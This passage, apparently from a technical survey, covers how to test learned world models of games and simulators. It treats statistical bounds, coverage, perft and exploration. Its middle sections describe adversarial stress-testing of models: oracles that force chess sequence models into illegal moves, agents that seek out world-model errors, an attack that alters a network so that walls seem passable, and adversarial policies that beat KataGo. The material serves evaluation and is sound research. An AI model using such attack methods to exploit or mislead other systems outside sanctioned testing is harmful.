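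Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, show that an observer who knows only that a program has run for t hours without failure should give even odds that it will run for another t hours. Similarly, 300 clean reference games would give such an observer about even odds that the next 300 will also be clean. A developer who has good reasons to trust the candidate, such as a complete set of written rules, can be more confident.

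Rare kinds of use should get more than their proportional share of the tests. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) estimates the chance of failure after t successful tests as 1/(2 + t). It adds up these estimates for the different kinds of use, weighting each by its frequency pᵢ:

Σ pᵢ / (2 + tᵢ).

For a fixed total number of tests, this sum is smallest when 2 + tᵢ is proportional to the square root of pᵢ. If 90 percent of use is ordinary and 10 percent unusual, the best split of 100 tests is 76 ordinary and 24 unusual. This split gives an estimated risk of 1.5 percent, compared with 1.8 percent for a 90–10 split. The same reasoning supports giving unusual opponents a larger share of test games than they have in practice.

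Telephone users make the same calls whether or not the switching program has a bug, so the program's operational profile exists before the test. A learned model differs because the planner uses it to choose moves. Once a faulty candidate has given a wrong answer, the reference player's games are no longer representative, which is another reason to include games by the candidate's own planner.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back on their earlier paper and note that faster computers make very long tests feasible, so the remaining doubt is more often about the test equipment and the source of the correct answers. Aguilar Martín had a problem of this kind. Programs for three different games kept crashing in the belief function, and he first blamed the language model. But his own specification had given one of the function's parameters the same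 name as another function that the program needed to call. The crashes stopped after he renamed the parameter. A mistake like this causes good candidates to be rejected, while a referee that shares a candidate's error would miss that error in every game.

### Other players and other opponents

One objection to the mixed test is that its useful limit applies only to the reference player. Another opponent might lead the game to positions that the reference player never visits, where a candidate could have serious errors. *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing for Maximizing Delivered Reliability* (2013) describes the same problem in ordinary software. A test plan that is best for one usage profile may do badly for another, and developers seldom know the true profile before release. Littlewood and Strigini likewise warn that reliability measured in one environment doesn't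 predict reliability in another.

No sampling test of practical size can cover every skilled player in a deep game. The random games in the mixture give a limit that holds for all players, but it includes the factor b^d. In Leduc poker with 4,000 random games, that limit is 490 percent. Beacon showed that the factor can't be reduced in general.

A developer usually needs a guarantee for one planner, and can match that planner by giving the reference player the same search program and number of simulations. If the planner changes, a new test is needed, even if the candidate model stays the same.

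In some games the choice of player may not matter much. Aguilar Martín used two approximate equilibria of very different quality to check how well random games cover Leduc poker, and both led to the same conclusion. The cruder one had an exploitability (the total that perfect opponents could gain against it) of 0.79 chips, and the better one had 0.084. But Leduc is a small game, and two approximations to the same equilibrium are more alike than two people with different styles.

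The opponent is harder to match than the planner. Let τ be the total variation distance between the reference games and the games the planner will really play, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to any event. The chance that a real game meets an undetected error is then at most

ln(1/δ) / (λN) + τ.

More test games reduce the first term but leave τ unchanged. In the half-and-half Leduc test, the first term is 0.075 percent, so a 1 percent difference between the two kinds of games would be about 13 times as large as the uncertainty left by the test. Measuring τ directly requires a large sample of real games, which a developer rarely has before release.

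## Searching for a state where the model is wrong

A tester who can't predict the planner's future opponents can search for errors directly instead of imitating players. In adversarial sampling, a program searches the states that legal moves can reach for any state about which the candidate answers a question differently from the referee. Random play and reference players reach states with probabilities that don't depend on whether the candidate and referee disagree there. The adversarial search looks for these disagreements even in states that players would rarely reach.

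Finding one such state proves that the candidate is wrong. A search that finds none rules out errors only in the states it checked. It is weaker evidence than the same number of clean random or reference games, because the 3/N limit holds only for games drawn from a fixed distribution.

Adversaries also differ in the information they use. A rules-only adversary uses only the true game, so it visits the same states in the same order whichever candidate model it is testing. An adaptive adversary queries the candidate before each choice and moves toward states where a wrong answer looks likely. It could also read the code of a code world model, but if the program omits a rule, no line of code shows the omission.

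A misled player resembles an adaptive adversary, but it finds only the errors that attract its planner. An adversary would also search the states that the planner avoids.

"Adversarial" has another common meaning. Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models*, study attackers who slightly alter the image a model receives, without changing the real environment, so that the model predicts from the wrong state or mixes up the actions. In adversarial sampling, the model always receives the correct state.

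### A rules-only search in Beacon

Aguilar Martín ran a rules-only search on Beacon with eight rounds, using the belief function that is wrong only in the final round. The search keeps a list of positions it has found but not yet examined, and always examines the deepest one next. At each position, it compares the candidate's beliefs with the referee's for both players, and it stops at the first mismatch. If the beliefs match, it adds to the list every next position in which the game continues.

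Every unsafe move in Beacon ends the game, so the search adds only one new position to its list at a time and follows a single line of play. That line has 17 positions: the start and one after each of the 16 safe moves. The search makes two checks at each position, 34 in total, and the last two reveal the error. A random test would need about 196,000 games for a 95 percent chance of reaching the last position.

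The search does so well on Beacon partly because the game never branches and the error is at the very end, where a deepest-first search goes first. In army5x5a, the same search could easily reach the 100-move cap with equal pieces, where a candidate without the tiebreak gives the right answer. It would then vary the last move, then the last two, and so on. With ten legal moves per position, varying the last six moves already gives a million lines, and perhaps none of them contains a capture. Searching the shallowest positions first would avoid this problem but would take far too long to get near move 100.

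Aguilar Martín likewise notes that the number of unexamined positions in games in general can grow exponentially. A search that stops early without finding an error does not prove that the candidate is correct.

### Chess games that force an illegal move

An adaptive adversary can limit this growth by following only the most promising move at each turn. Balogh and Jelasity (2026) did this in chess in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*. They tested sequence models, neural networks that learn from lists of moves to predict the next one. These networks aren't given the board or the rules, so whatever they learn about them is implicit in their predictions.

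For a legal sequence of moves s, let W(s) be the set of legal next moves and m(s) the move that the model predicts. The model is sound if m(s) is in W(s) for every legal sequence s that has a legal continuation, so a single counterexample disproves soundness. Soundness concerns only which moves are legal, which is one of the things a planner uses a model to determine, and a sound model may still fail to predict some legal moves.

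The adversary plays White and the model plays Black. On each turn the adversary gives every legal move a score and plays the one with the highest score. It succeeds if the model replies with an illegal move or wrongly predicts that the game is over. In the strongest version, the illegal-move oracle, the score of a move a is

score(a) = the largest M(b | s, a) over all illegal replies b,

where M(b | s, a) is the probability that the model gives to reply b after the game so far and the move a. The adversary therefore plays the move after which the model is most inclined toward some particular illegal reply.

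Balogh and Jelasity compared this with two other adversaries. The board-state oracle uses a probe, a small classifier trained to read the board position from the network's internal activations, and plays the move that causes the largest error in the probe's reading of the board. Adversarial detours, a method from earlier work, plays the legal move to which the model assigns the lowest probability. They also tested an opponent that moves at random and one that plays the legal moves to which the model assigns the highest probability.

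They trained 24 models, using four training methods on each of six collections of games. Three collections contain random games and three contain stronger play. The table shows the six models trained only to predict what comes next. Each model started from 1,000 ten-move openings from its own training games and chose randomly among its four most likely continuations at each step.

| Training games | Legal predictions on new games | Random opponent forces an error | Illegal-move oracle forces an error |
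|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.34% | 96.3% | 99.8% |
| 2 million random | 99.14% | 88.6% | 99.5% |
| 10 million random | 99.86% | 70.3% | 95.8% |
| 500,000 high-quality | 96.40% | 95.4% | 99.8% |
| 8 million with the chess engine Stockfish as White | 99.77% | 32.6% | 78.7% |
| 16 million human games from Lichess | 99.85% | 24.6% | 65.4% |

None of the 24 models was sound. The Lichess model predicts an illegal move only about once in 670 moves of ordinary games, yet the oracle forced an error in two out of three games. As with the army5x5a tiebreak, the average error over positions is low even though the error decides games.

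The models trained on large collections of strong games look the safest, perhaps partly because they beat a random opponent before they have time to make a mistake. When the models always played the move they rated most likely, games against a random opponent lasted about 50 moves after the opening for the Lichess model and 107 for the model trained on 10 million random games.

Balogh and Jelasity suspected another reason. A model trained on good games predicts good moves, which are also legal, and these keep the game in familiar territory. They replaced the usual openings with random legal moves and let the Lichess model play its likeliest move every time:

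| Opening | Random opponent forces an error | Illegal-move oracle forces an error |
|---|---|---|
| Ten moves from a training game | 10.7% | about 39% |
| 20 random moves | 24.4% | 66.7% |
| 40 random moves | 36.0% | 78.5% |
| 60 random moves | 49.5% | 86.4% |

Here a model does well in the kind of games people play and much worse after random moves. The army5x5a result was the reverse, with a candidate that was right about random games and wrong at the end of long ones. In both cases, the tests most like the training data made the model look better than it was.

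How often an adversary forces an error depends heavily on the score it uses. On the Lichess model with ordinary openings, the board-state oracle and adversarial detours each forced an error in only about 6 percent of games, fewer than random moves did. The board-state oracle made the probe's board less accurate, but the model still mostly predicted legal moves, so its predictions seem to depend little on the board that the probe recovers. A tester who had tried only these two adversaries would have greatly overestimated the model's reliability.

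Some of the errors matter more than others. In about half of the oracle's successes against the model trained on 10 million random games, the model wrongly predicted that the game had ended. Many models also broke down suddenly after 150 moves, the length of the longest training games. Few human games last that long. Balogh and Jelasity repeated the experiment with a newer network design, LLaMA, and again found no sound model.

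The oracle is also slow. Against the model trained on 10 million random games, one game with the oracle took 28.7 seconds on a graphics processor, compared with 0.9 seconds for a random opponent. Dividing by the success rates gives about 30 seconds per error for the oracle and 1.3 for random moves. A tester who needs just one counterexample should therefore try random moves first, and use the oracle if those produce no errors.

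### An adversary held near ordinary play

In chess, the adversary searches one move ahead. An adversary can also learn from experience which long sequences of actions lead to errors. *Introducing PROWL* (Hawke, 2026) announced such a system from Odyssey, a company that builds world models. The system's agent plays Minecraft and earns a reward when the world model predicts the game badly. Odyssey retrains the model on the games the agent finds.

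*PROWL* (Güzel, Seidenschwarz and colleagues, 2026) uses a video generator with 1.3 billion parameters as its world model, trained on recordings of people looking for caves. The agent acts in the real game, and the world model predicts the video that the same actions should produce. Each game's score rises with the difference between the predicted and real images and the difference in their motion. The score also rises if the model's error on that game has grown since the last scoring and falls if it has shrunk, so games that the model has learned to predict lose priority.

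The agent starts as a copy of a program that learned to play from videos of people, and a frozen copy serves as a reference player. This player imitates human behaviour and need not be strong. The agent is trained to maximise

score − c · KL(agent, reference),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the states that the agent visits. It is zero when the two players choose actions with the same probabilities, and grows as the agent chooses actions that the reference player rarely would. The number c sets how strongly this counts.

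With a weak constraint of c = 0.5, the agent learned to swing the camera around about twice as fast as the agents trained with a larger c. This produced large errors, but fine-tuning on them did little to improve the model elsewhere. The agents with c at 1.0 or 1.5 didn't do this, and they found 27 combinations of actions that appeared neither in the human recordings nor in the frozen player's games. The agent with c = 0.5 found none of these. The agent with c = 1.5 found fewer than the one with c = 1.0 because the stronger constraint limited what it could discover.

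The agents found harder cases. Before any retraining on the games they collected, the world model's average image error on those games was 0.83, compared with 0.56 on new human recordings of the cave task. The higher figure overstates how often an agent hits an error, because the system deliberately keeps high-scoring games and some of them came from the camera-swinging agent. Güzel and colleagues also ran each setting only once.

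PROWL is a training method and doesn't accept or reject models. A tester could still use its agent, stop after the search, and inspect the worst games. That would give a list of errors but no upper bound on how often they occur.

### Choosing an action before its result is known

PROWL learns the size of an error by acting in the real game. On a physical robot, each trial takes time and may break something, so it helps to predict which action will expose an error. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Verifier*, do this in five steps:

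1. A generator trained on videos proposes several plausible next situations.
2. For each one, an inverse model infers the action that would lead there from the current state.
3. The world model predicts the result of each of these actions.
4. The program measures how far each prediction is from the proposed situation.
5. The robot carries out the action with the largest discrepancy, and the program records what really happens.

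A simpler method would be to pick the action about which the world model is least certain. Liu and colleagues argue that this fails where it matters most, because a model's uncertainty estimates miss the same things the model does. For example, the cart model without a wall predicts that the cart will pass through the wall, with no sign of uncertainty. Several models trained on the same data without collisions would probably make the same prediction. The video generator learns from a separate source, so it can contradict the world model.

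Liu and colleagues tested the method in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with keys, balls and other objects. They trained a world model on 200 transitions and added 100 in each later round. After two rounds, the method's prediction error was close to that of an oracle that chose transitions by their true error. Choosing transitions at random or by the model's own uncertainty did worse. They explain that most transitions in the data are simple movements, so a random choice rarely includes an interaction with an object.

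A tester with a fast rules engine can compare a prediction with the true result in almost no time, so World Action Verifier is most useful where getting the true result is slow or expensive. It can miss errors in situations that the generator's videos never show, because the generator is unlikely to propose them. A large discrepancy can also come from a mistake by the generator or the inverse model, and only the real trial shows which one was wrong.

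Another kind of search changes the model instead of the state. Radji and Maillard (2025), in *How Hard is it to Confuse a World Model?*, trained a neural network on random movement in a small maze. They compared the best route to the goal with a worse one that tries to go through a wall. They then altered the network's predictions until the worse route looked better, while keeping the predictions along the better route as close as possible to the originals.

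The successful alteration let the agent pass through walls and changed little else, so the altered network resembles the cart model without a wall. Better-trained networks were harder to alter. The search first succeeded after 165 steps for the least trained network and after 1,506 for the most trained.

Radji and Maillard propose this as a guide to exploration, but a tester could also use it by checking the altered states against the referee. The evidence comes from one maze and small networks, and the number of steps also depends on the search method.

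### Earlier searches for rare failures

In the 2010s, engineers were already using this kind of search on complete systems rather than world models. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee (2018) searched simulations of a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system for near collisions. A reinforcement learning program chooses events in the simulator to find the most likely path to a failure. Lee also describes a version that searches for failures that occur in one system but not in another, which is similar to comparing a candidate model with the true rules.

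In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) looked for starting positions from which a trained agent fails. One of their agents controls a simulated humanoid, which typically fell about once in 110,000 random episodes. Those falls were too rare to train a failure predictor on, so the researchers trained it on the agent's earlier, clumsier versions and used it to choose starting positions for the finished agent. With this method they typically found a fall after 33 episodes, and a crash in a driving simulator after 5 episodes instead of 1,000. The method assumes that weaker versions fail in similar ways to the final one, so it could miss a failure that appears only late in training.

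The best-known example comes from Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) trained a program against a frozen copy of KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The trained program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although amateur players could beat it. It wins by capturing a large ring-shaped group of stones that KataGo fails to protect. Training it took less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

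KataGo searches with the true rules of Go, so the fault was in how it judged positions, not in a world model. The weakness is still relevant because an enormous number of games between strong players had not removed it. Human experts learned to use the strategy without a computer's help, and it also worked on other Go programs. Wang and colleagues found that versions of KataGo trained to resist the attack still had the weakness. In 2026, the chess and Minecraft studies applied the same kind of attack to a program's predictions instead of its choice of moves.

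### Errors that no competent game would meet

An adversary can waste a tester's time on errors that don't matter. For instance, an unrestricted search would have quickly rejected the accepted tic-tac-toe program because it lists moves in finished positions, although those moves never affect play. The camera-swinging agent in Minecraft is a similar case.

But the Go attack shows that a model's error can matter even if competent play would never reach it. The winning program plays badly by ordinary standards, which is how it reaches positions where KataGo blunders. Whether such an error matters depends on whom the planner will face, because an opponent in a competitive game may steer play into strange states on purpose, and nobody does that to the cart.

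**Keeping the adversary realistic.** PROWL's penalty is one way to exclude irrelevant errors. Its strength can be worked out for a whole game. Let K be the KL divergence added up over all the moves of the adversary's average game, and suppose that the adversary enters a region E in every game. Sorting games into those that enter E and those that don't can only lower the divergence between the two players, so K is at least ln(1/q), where q is the reference player's chance of entering E. Therefore

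q ≥ e^(−K).

In Beacon, if the reference is random play and the adversary always makes the safe choice, each of the 16 moves adds ln 2 to K. K is therefore about 11.1 and q is at least 2^−16, which is exactly the chance that a random game reaches the final round.

The formula also shows that a limit on the divergence of each move can be a loose constraint on the whole game. A divergence of 0.1 per move is small, but over 100 moves K is 10, and the adversary may be exploring a region that the reference player enters in only one game in 22,000. A tester would need to limit the total divergence over the game. PROWL does not limit this total, because its agent can accept a larger penalty in return for a larger error.

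A tight constraint also excludes errors that only an unusual opponent would expose. An adversary constrained to stay close to strong Go play would probably not have found the attack on KataGo.

**Weighting by reach.** A tester can instead let the adversary go anywhere and correct for it afterwards. Uesato and colleagues do this with importance weights. Suppose that the adversary plays a game g with probability P_adv(g) and the reference player would play it with probability P_ref(g). The average over n adversarial games of

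d(g) · P_ref(g) / P_adv(g)

is then an unbiased estimate of the reference player's chance of meeting an error, where d(g) is 1 if the game exposes one. If half of the adversary's games expose an error and the reference player is a thousand times less likely to play each of them, the estimate is 0.05 percent.

The estimate is unbiased only if the adversary has some chance of playing every faulty game that the reference player might play. An adversary that always picks the highest-scoring move doesn't meet this condition. The tester must also know how likely the adversary and the reference player each are to make each move. In long games the weights become extreme. If the adversary is twice as likely as the reference player to make each of 50 moves, the weight is about 10^−15. A few rare games with large weights can then determine the estimate. Uesato and colleagues avoided this problem by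 weighting only the starting positions.

Adaptive stress testing uses likelihood to choose among failures. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) defines the task as finding the most probable sequence of states and actions that ends in a failure. In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), the reward combines the likelihood of each step with whether a failure occurred. This shows a tester the most plausible failure first, but it doesn't give the total risk. A thousand different failure paths with a probability of 1 in 10,000 each add up to 10 percent, far more than a single path with a probability of 1 percent.

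Some errors are frequent but harmless, like the excess drag in the cart model. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) therefore bases the search's reward on the severity of a failure as well as its likelihood. For a planner, the natural measure of severity is how much worse the error makes it play. A tester could start games from the state that the adversary found and compare how well the planner plays with the candidate model and with the true rules.

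That takes many matches, and the result holds only for the planner and opponent used. The matches can also miss the harm. The army5x5a candidate is wrong only once the game is over, so playing on from there shows no loss. The tester would have to start from an earlier position, and it isn't obvious how much earlier.

A developer who wants to estimate the expected harm needs both weights. But estimating how likely play is to reach a state requires a reference player, which introduces uncertainty about future opponents that a rules-only search avoids.

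A code world model can match the rules exactly, so a developer can treat any mismatch in a position the planner might query as a fault to fix, without estimating how often that position would occur. A neural model is nearly always slightly wrong somewhere, so an adversary will keep finding errors in it. The developer then needs some way to weight those errors to decide which ones should lead to rejecting the model.

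## Covering every state that some player could reach

Weighting errors by how often they come up requires guessing who will play. A developer can avoid guessing by checking the candidate in every state that legal moves can produce. A candidate that passes this check is correct for every player, including new opponents and future planners.

The check also covers positions that a planner visits only during search. Suppose the candidate gives the referee's answer in every reachable state. The planner starts its search from a real position, and the candidate predicts the correct next state for each legal move. That state is also reachable, so the next prediction is correct too, and so on along every line the planner searches. The planner never gets a wrong answer, so by the query bound its play cost is zero.

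As with the closed ring, errors outside the reachable states do no harm. In one of Aguilar Martín's simulators, a slab stops any vehicle that touches it. The larger of his GPT-5 models wrote 20 programs for this simulator, and 19 passed both the acceptance test and a second, independent test even though they left out the slab. They were wrong only about places the vehicle could never occupy.

### How many random games reach everything

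Random play can choose any legal move, so with enough games it enters every reachable state. Aguilar Martín calculated how many games are enough to check a belief function in a card game. The function gives one answer for each information set, so a single visit to a set reveals a wrong answer there if the test compares the whole answer with the referee's.

Let M be the number of information sets and π_min the chance that one random game enters the rarest of them. All N games miss that set with probability (1 − π_min)^N. The chance that they miss at least one set is no more than the sum over all the sets, which is at most M · e^(−N·π_min). This falls to δ or below when

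N ≥ ln(M/δ) / π_min.

Kuhn poker has 12 information sets. The three rarest are those in which the first player checks and then faces a bet, one for each card that player can hold. Random players reach each of these three in 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/12 of games. With δ = 0.05, the formula gives 12 × ln(240), or 66 games. This is more than needed because the formula treats all 12 sets as if they were as rare as those three. Adding up the exact probabilities shows that 48 games are enough.

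Unlike the 3/N limit, this guarantee doesn't require fresh games. Once a set of games covers every information set, no wrong belief function can pass, even one that a language model fitted to those same games.

Leduc poker has 576 information sets, and random play reaches the rarest about once in 2,900 games. The formula then requires about 27,000 games, so the theorem does not certify Aguilar Martín's test of 8,000. A tester who knew only the rules, and not the exact probabilities, would have to assume a worst case of 1/(120 × 3⁶), because a particular deal of three cards has a 1 in 120 chance and up to six moves, each with up to three choices, can lead to an information set. This raises the requirement to 818,000 games.

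Aguilar Martín then checked whether the 8,000 random games at least covered the situations that good players meet. A search program entered 146 information sets in 200 games, and the 8,000 games had at most a 2.7 percent chance of missing any of these. They had at most a 2.1 percent chance of missing any of the 316 sets that his approximate equilibrium enters at least once in 1,000 games. The other 260 sets have no such guarantee.

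A Leduc player's observation drops the first round's betting once the second round begins, so it merges situations with different betting histories. The solver isn't guaranteed to converge to an equilibrium for players who forget earlier information, so Aguilar Martín gave it the full betting history and merged the situations after computing the equilibrium.

An opponent who plays badly can still bring the game into one of the 260 uncertified sets, where the developer's planner has to respond. In Leduc, the simplest way to cover these players is to play 27,000 random games instead of 8,000. The equilibrium result is more useful in games where a full test would take too long.

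### Visiting each state once

Most moves in random play lead to states already visited. Enumeration avoids this repetition by keeping a list of positions. It starts with the opening position, compares all of the candidate's answers with the referee's, and adds every next position that isn't yet on the list. It then does the same for each new position until none is left. The next positions have to come from the referee, because if the candidate supplied them and wrongly ended the game early, the search would not continue past that point.

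Aguilar Martín's check of tic-tac-toe enumerated all 5,478 reachable states and compared each of the 16,167 transitions once. By the formula above, random play would need about 19,500 games to cover every position with 95 percent confidence, because the rarest positions occur in only one game in 1,680. That is roughly 150,000 moves, nine times as many as enumeration makes.

He judged that enumerating the states of the larger games would take too much computation. He counted more than 3 million reachable states in Trike on a board with sides of six cells, and expects army5x5a to have far more. This is partly because a state in army5x5a includes the move number, which the 100-move cap depends on, so the same arrangement of pieces can count as many different states.

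### Counting move sequences

Three million states is a small number by the standards of chess programming. Programmers check their chess engines with perft, short for performance test. The engine counts every legal sequence of moves of a given length from a given position, and the programmer compares the total with the known correct count.

Acher and Jézéquel (2026), in *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, treat perft as an exact test of an engine's legal moves. Perft counts the legal move sequences of a given length from a position. They had coding agents write 34 chess engines in 17 languages. The correct counts don't depend on the language, so the same numbers apply to every engine.

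The programming guide for the engine Mediocre Chess lists the correct totals from the opening position. The table shows some of them next to the number of distinct positions that can arise after the same number of moves, counting each player's move separately.

| Moves | Legal sequences | Distinct positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 8,902 | 5,362 |
| 5 | 4,865,609 | 822,518 |
| 7 | 3,195,901,860 | 96,400,068 |
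| 10 | 69,352,859,712,417 | 85,375,278,064 |

After ten moves there are about 800 times as many move sequences as positions, because players can reach the same position through many move orders. Enumeration can avoid this repeated work by keeping a list of visited positions, but the list takes memory.

When a total is wrong, the programmer splits it by first move to find a branch with the wrong count, plays that move and counts again from the new position. Repeating this leads to a position where the engine's list of legal moves is wrong.

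Short move sequences from the opening seldom include promotions or unusual checks, so programmers also count from positions chosen for their difficulty. Even these counts can miss an error. Bryant's *You gotta love Perft... just not too much!* (2019) describes how his engine Colossus passed tests covering hundreds of billions of positions, then announced a mate in 8 in a chess problem with a mate in 89. The engine missed some legal replies to a check, but only when Black could block the check by promoting a pawn.

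Other programmers in the same discussion disagreed about the remedy. Uri Blass suggested taking a large file of recorded games and adding up two-move counts from every position in it. Martin Sedlak preferred 20 or 30 artificial positions that test the known difficulties, because he thought 99.9 percent of positions from games would test nothing new. Blass replied that nobody can think of all the difficult cases in advance. He had once believed that two pieces could never give check along rook lines at the same time, but a pawn that captures and promotes can cause this. Shallow counts are quick, so a tester can easily use both methods.

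Perft would miss the error in army5x5a. A candidate without the tiebreak ends the game at the same move as the referee and differs only in who wins, so its counts would be correct at every depth. Counting wins, losses and draws separately would reveal the error, but only if the tester started near the end of the game, for example at move 97 with unequal pieces, because sequences counted from the opening never get close to move 100.

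### Saving progress toward rare states

A tester can reach deep states without enumerating every earlier state by saving a state and continuing from it. Random play, by contrast, starts over whenever a game ends. In 2019, researchers at Uber AI Labs presented Go-Explore, a program for Atari games in which random actions almost never earn a reward. It keeps an archive of states it has reached, restores one of them, takes random actions from there, and adds any new kind of state to the archive. It groups similar screens to keep the archive manageable.

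*SUN* (2026) uses a related rule for agents controlled by neural networks, preferring at each step goal states that the agent can reach but has seldom visited. It notes that algorithms with exact guarantees of covering every reachable state don't scale to such agents.

Save-and-return changes the odds of reaching each state, so a clean run doesn't show how rare the remaining errors are. Splitting, a method for estimating the chances of rare events, keeps track of the odds. In Beacon, where one unsafe move loses, it would work as follows:

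1. Start 1,000 random games and play one move in each. About half survive.
2. Record the fraction that survived, and replace each lost game with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor.
3. Repeat this for all 16 moves of the eight-round game.
4. Multiply the 16 fractions together.

The product estimates the chance that a random game reaches the final round, which is 1 in 65,536. The procedure takes 16,000 moves, and its typical error is about 13 percent. Ordinary random play would need about 4 million games, or 8 million moves, for the same accuracy. Several hundred copies also reach the final round, where the tester can check the candidate.

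Splitting helps only if the tester picks a measure of progress that leads toward the error. The number of moves survived works for Beacon, and probably for army5x5a, where about half of the random games that reach the cap have unequal pieces at that point. If the error depended on an unusual arrangement of pieces early in the game, copying the longest-lasting games would not help. The copies also share much of their history, so a thousand copies are weaker evidence than a thousand independent games.

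### Learning to reach each state

Go-Explore and splitting both need an environment that can return to a saved state. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) showed how to cover an environment without that ability, using an agent that begins every episode at the start and doesn't know the environment's rules beforehand.

Some states are so hard to reach that no way of playing gets there often, and no practical test could cover them. Jin and colleagues therefore call a state δ-significant at step h if some policy (a rule for choosing actions) reaches it at that step with probability at least δ. Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in an episode. The algorithm works through every combination of a state and a step:

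1. It gives the agent a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step, and nothing otherwise.
2. It runs an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns policies that reach the state as often as possible.
3. It changes these policies so that they choose a random action once they arrive.
4. It adds them to a pool.

The algorithm then collects its data by repeatedly drawing a policy from the pool and playing it. For every significant state s, every action a and every policy π,

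P_π(s,a) / μ(s,a) ≤ 2SAH,

where P_π(s,a) is the chance that π takes the action in that state at the given step, and μ(s,a) is the same chance for the pool. The factor SH appears because only one part of the pool in SH aims for this state. That part takes each action one time in A, which gives the factor A. The 2 allows for its policies reaching the state only half as often as the best policy would.

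A tester can turn this into a limit for every player. If N games from the pool are clean, then with 95 percent confidence a game from the pool meets an error with probability at most 3/N. At each step, any other player's chance of meeting the error is at most 2SAH times as large. Adding up the H steps, and allowing for the states that are not significant, gives

chance that any player meets an error ≤ 6SAH²/N + SHδ.

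In a two-player game, the agent has to choose the moves for both sides, so that its policies include every pair of players.

This limit contains the number of states in place of the factor b^d from the earlier limit for all players. Beacon with eight rounds has five situations at each step, one for each of the four possible deals while the game is still going and one for a lost game. With two actions and 17 steps, 2SAH is 2 × 5 × 2 × 17 = 340, while the reach ratio for random play is 65,536.

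But the pool's policies have to be learned first. The number of episodes that Jin and colleagues' theorem requires for each target grows like S²AH⁴/δ, and S²AH⁴ alone is about 4 million here. Testing Beacon with random play takes only 196,000 episodes. The theorem is a worst-case result, so the algorithm might need fewer episodes in practice, but it is guaranteed to need fewer than random play only in much longer games.

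Jin and colleagues also proved that preparing for every possible reward takes about S times as many episodes as learning to do well on one reward chosen beforehand. No algorithm can avoid most of these extra episodes, but a tester who has the true rules can, by looking up where each move leads instead of estimating it from many episodes.

### The best possible sampler

How much a sampler can improve on random play depends on the environment. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2022) measures this with the coverability coefficient. A sampler's worst-case ratio is the largest ratio between any policy's chance of being in a state and taking an action there, and the sampler's chance of the same. Coverability is the smallest worst-case ratio that any sampler can achieve. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as the best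 concentrability (the ratio used in offline learning) that any fixed dataset could have.

Xie and colleagues prove that it equals

C = max over steps h of Σ (best chance of reaching s and taking a at step h),

where the sum runs over all pairs of a state s and an action a. A sampler that draws each pair in proportion to its best chance achieves this. If the best chance of a pair is p, the sampler draws it with probability p/C or more, so no policy can visit it more than C times as often.

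In Beacon, each of the four deals has a chance of 1/4, and a careful player can survive to any step and then take either action. These state-action pairs contribute 4 × 2 × 1/4 = 2 to the sum. If all lost games are treated as one state, that state adds at most 2 more. The coverability of Beacon is therefore at most 4 however many rounds it has, while the reach ratio for random play quadruples with each extra round.

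Coverability, C, is never more than S × A, and it can be far smaller. An Atari game can show an enormous number of screens, but if they all depend on a small number of underlying states, C depends only on those states. Xie and colleagues also prove that an agent can explore efficiently whenever C is small, even if it isn't told the best sampler. Their proof assumes that the agent's function class can represent certain value functions exactly, which may not hold for a real neural network.

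### Whether any test can certify every player

Beacon shows that a test made of independent random games needs exponentially many of them, but it doesn't show this for other samplers. It therefore doesn't prove Aguilar Martín's claim that in deep games no sampling test of practical size can give a guarantee for all competent players, though he cites it as the proof.

In Beacon, a sampler that records safe moves can try both moves at each of the 16 turns, then continue from the one that didn't lose. For all four deals, this takes 16 × 2 × 4 = 128 transitions, which cover every surviving line of play and every way to lose. With 20 rounds it takes 320 transitions, whereas a random test needs about 3 trillion games. All competent players make the same moves up to the final round, so one reference game per deal covers those moves.

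The claim is true of other games, but for a different reason. In a version of Beacon where both moves are always safe and the board records every move, there are 65,536 possible final positions after 16 moves, and a candidate could be wrong in exactly one of them. A test that checks K of these positions will always have some position that it checks with a probability of at most K/65,536, and a pair of players could go to that position in every game. Remembering safe moves doesn't help, because every move is safe, and random play is already as good as any other sampler.

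Large board games resemble the changed version more than the original. In a game without dice or hidden cards, for each position that can arise, some pair of players reaches it with certainty, so coverability is at least the number of positions that can arise at a single step. Chess has 85 billion possible positions after ten moves and an estimated 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions in all. Continuous simulators have a similar problem. Dividing each coordinate into ten intervals gives 1,000 cells for the cart, which has three coordinates, and a million for a system with six.

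This argument assumes that an error can affect a single arbitrary position. Mistakes in a program are usually broader, because a wrong or missing line affects every position that meets its condition. Bryant's mistake affected a whole class of positions, and any one of them would have exposed it. If the referee is a program, the tester can read its conditions and check that the test triggers each one, including unusual combinations. For instance, the army5x5a referee has a branch for games that reach the cap with unequal pieces. If no test game had run that branch, the tester could set up a position that does. Triggering every condition does not prove that the candidate is right in every position, and the method is of no use for a neural network whose errors follow no written condition.

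## What each check costs and what access it needs

A tester can easily set up a chosen position, such as move 97 of army5x5a with unequal pieces, when the true environment is a program on their own computer, but this is impossible when it is a robot's surroundings or a game server that someone else runs. The true environment therefore limits which checks a tester can use.

### Levels of access

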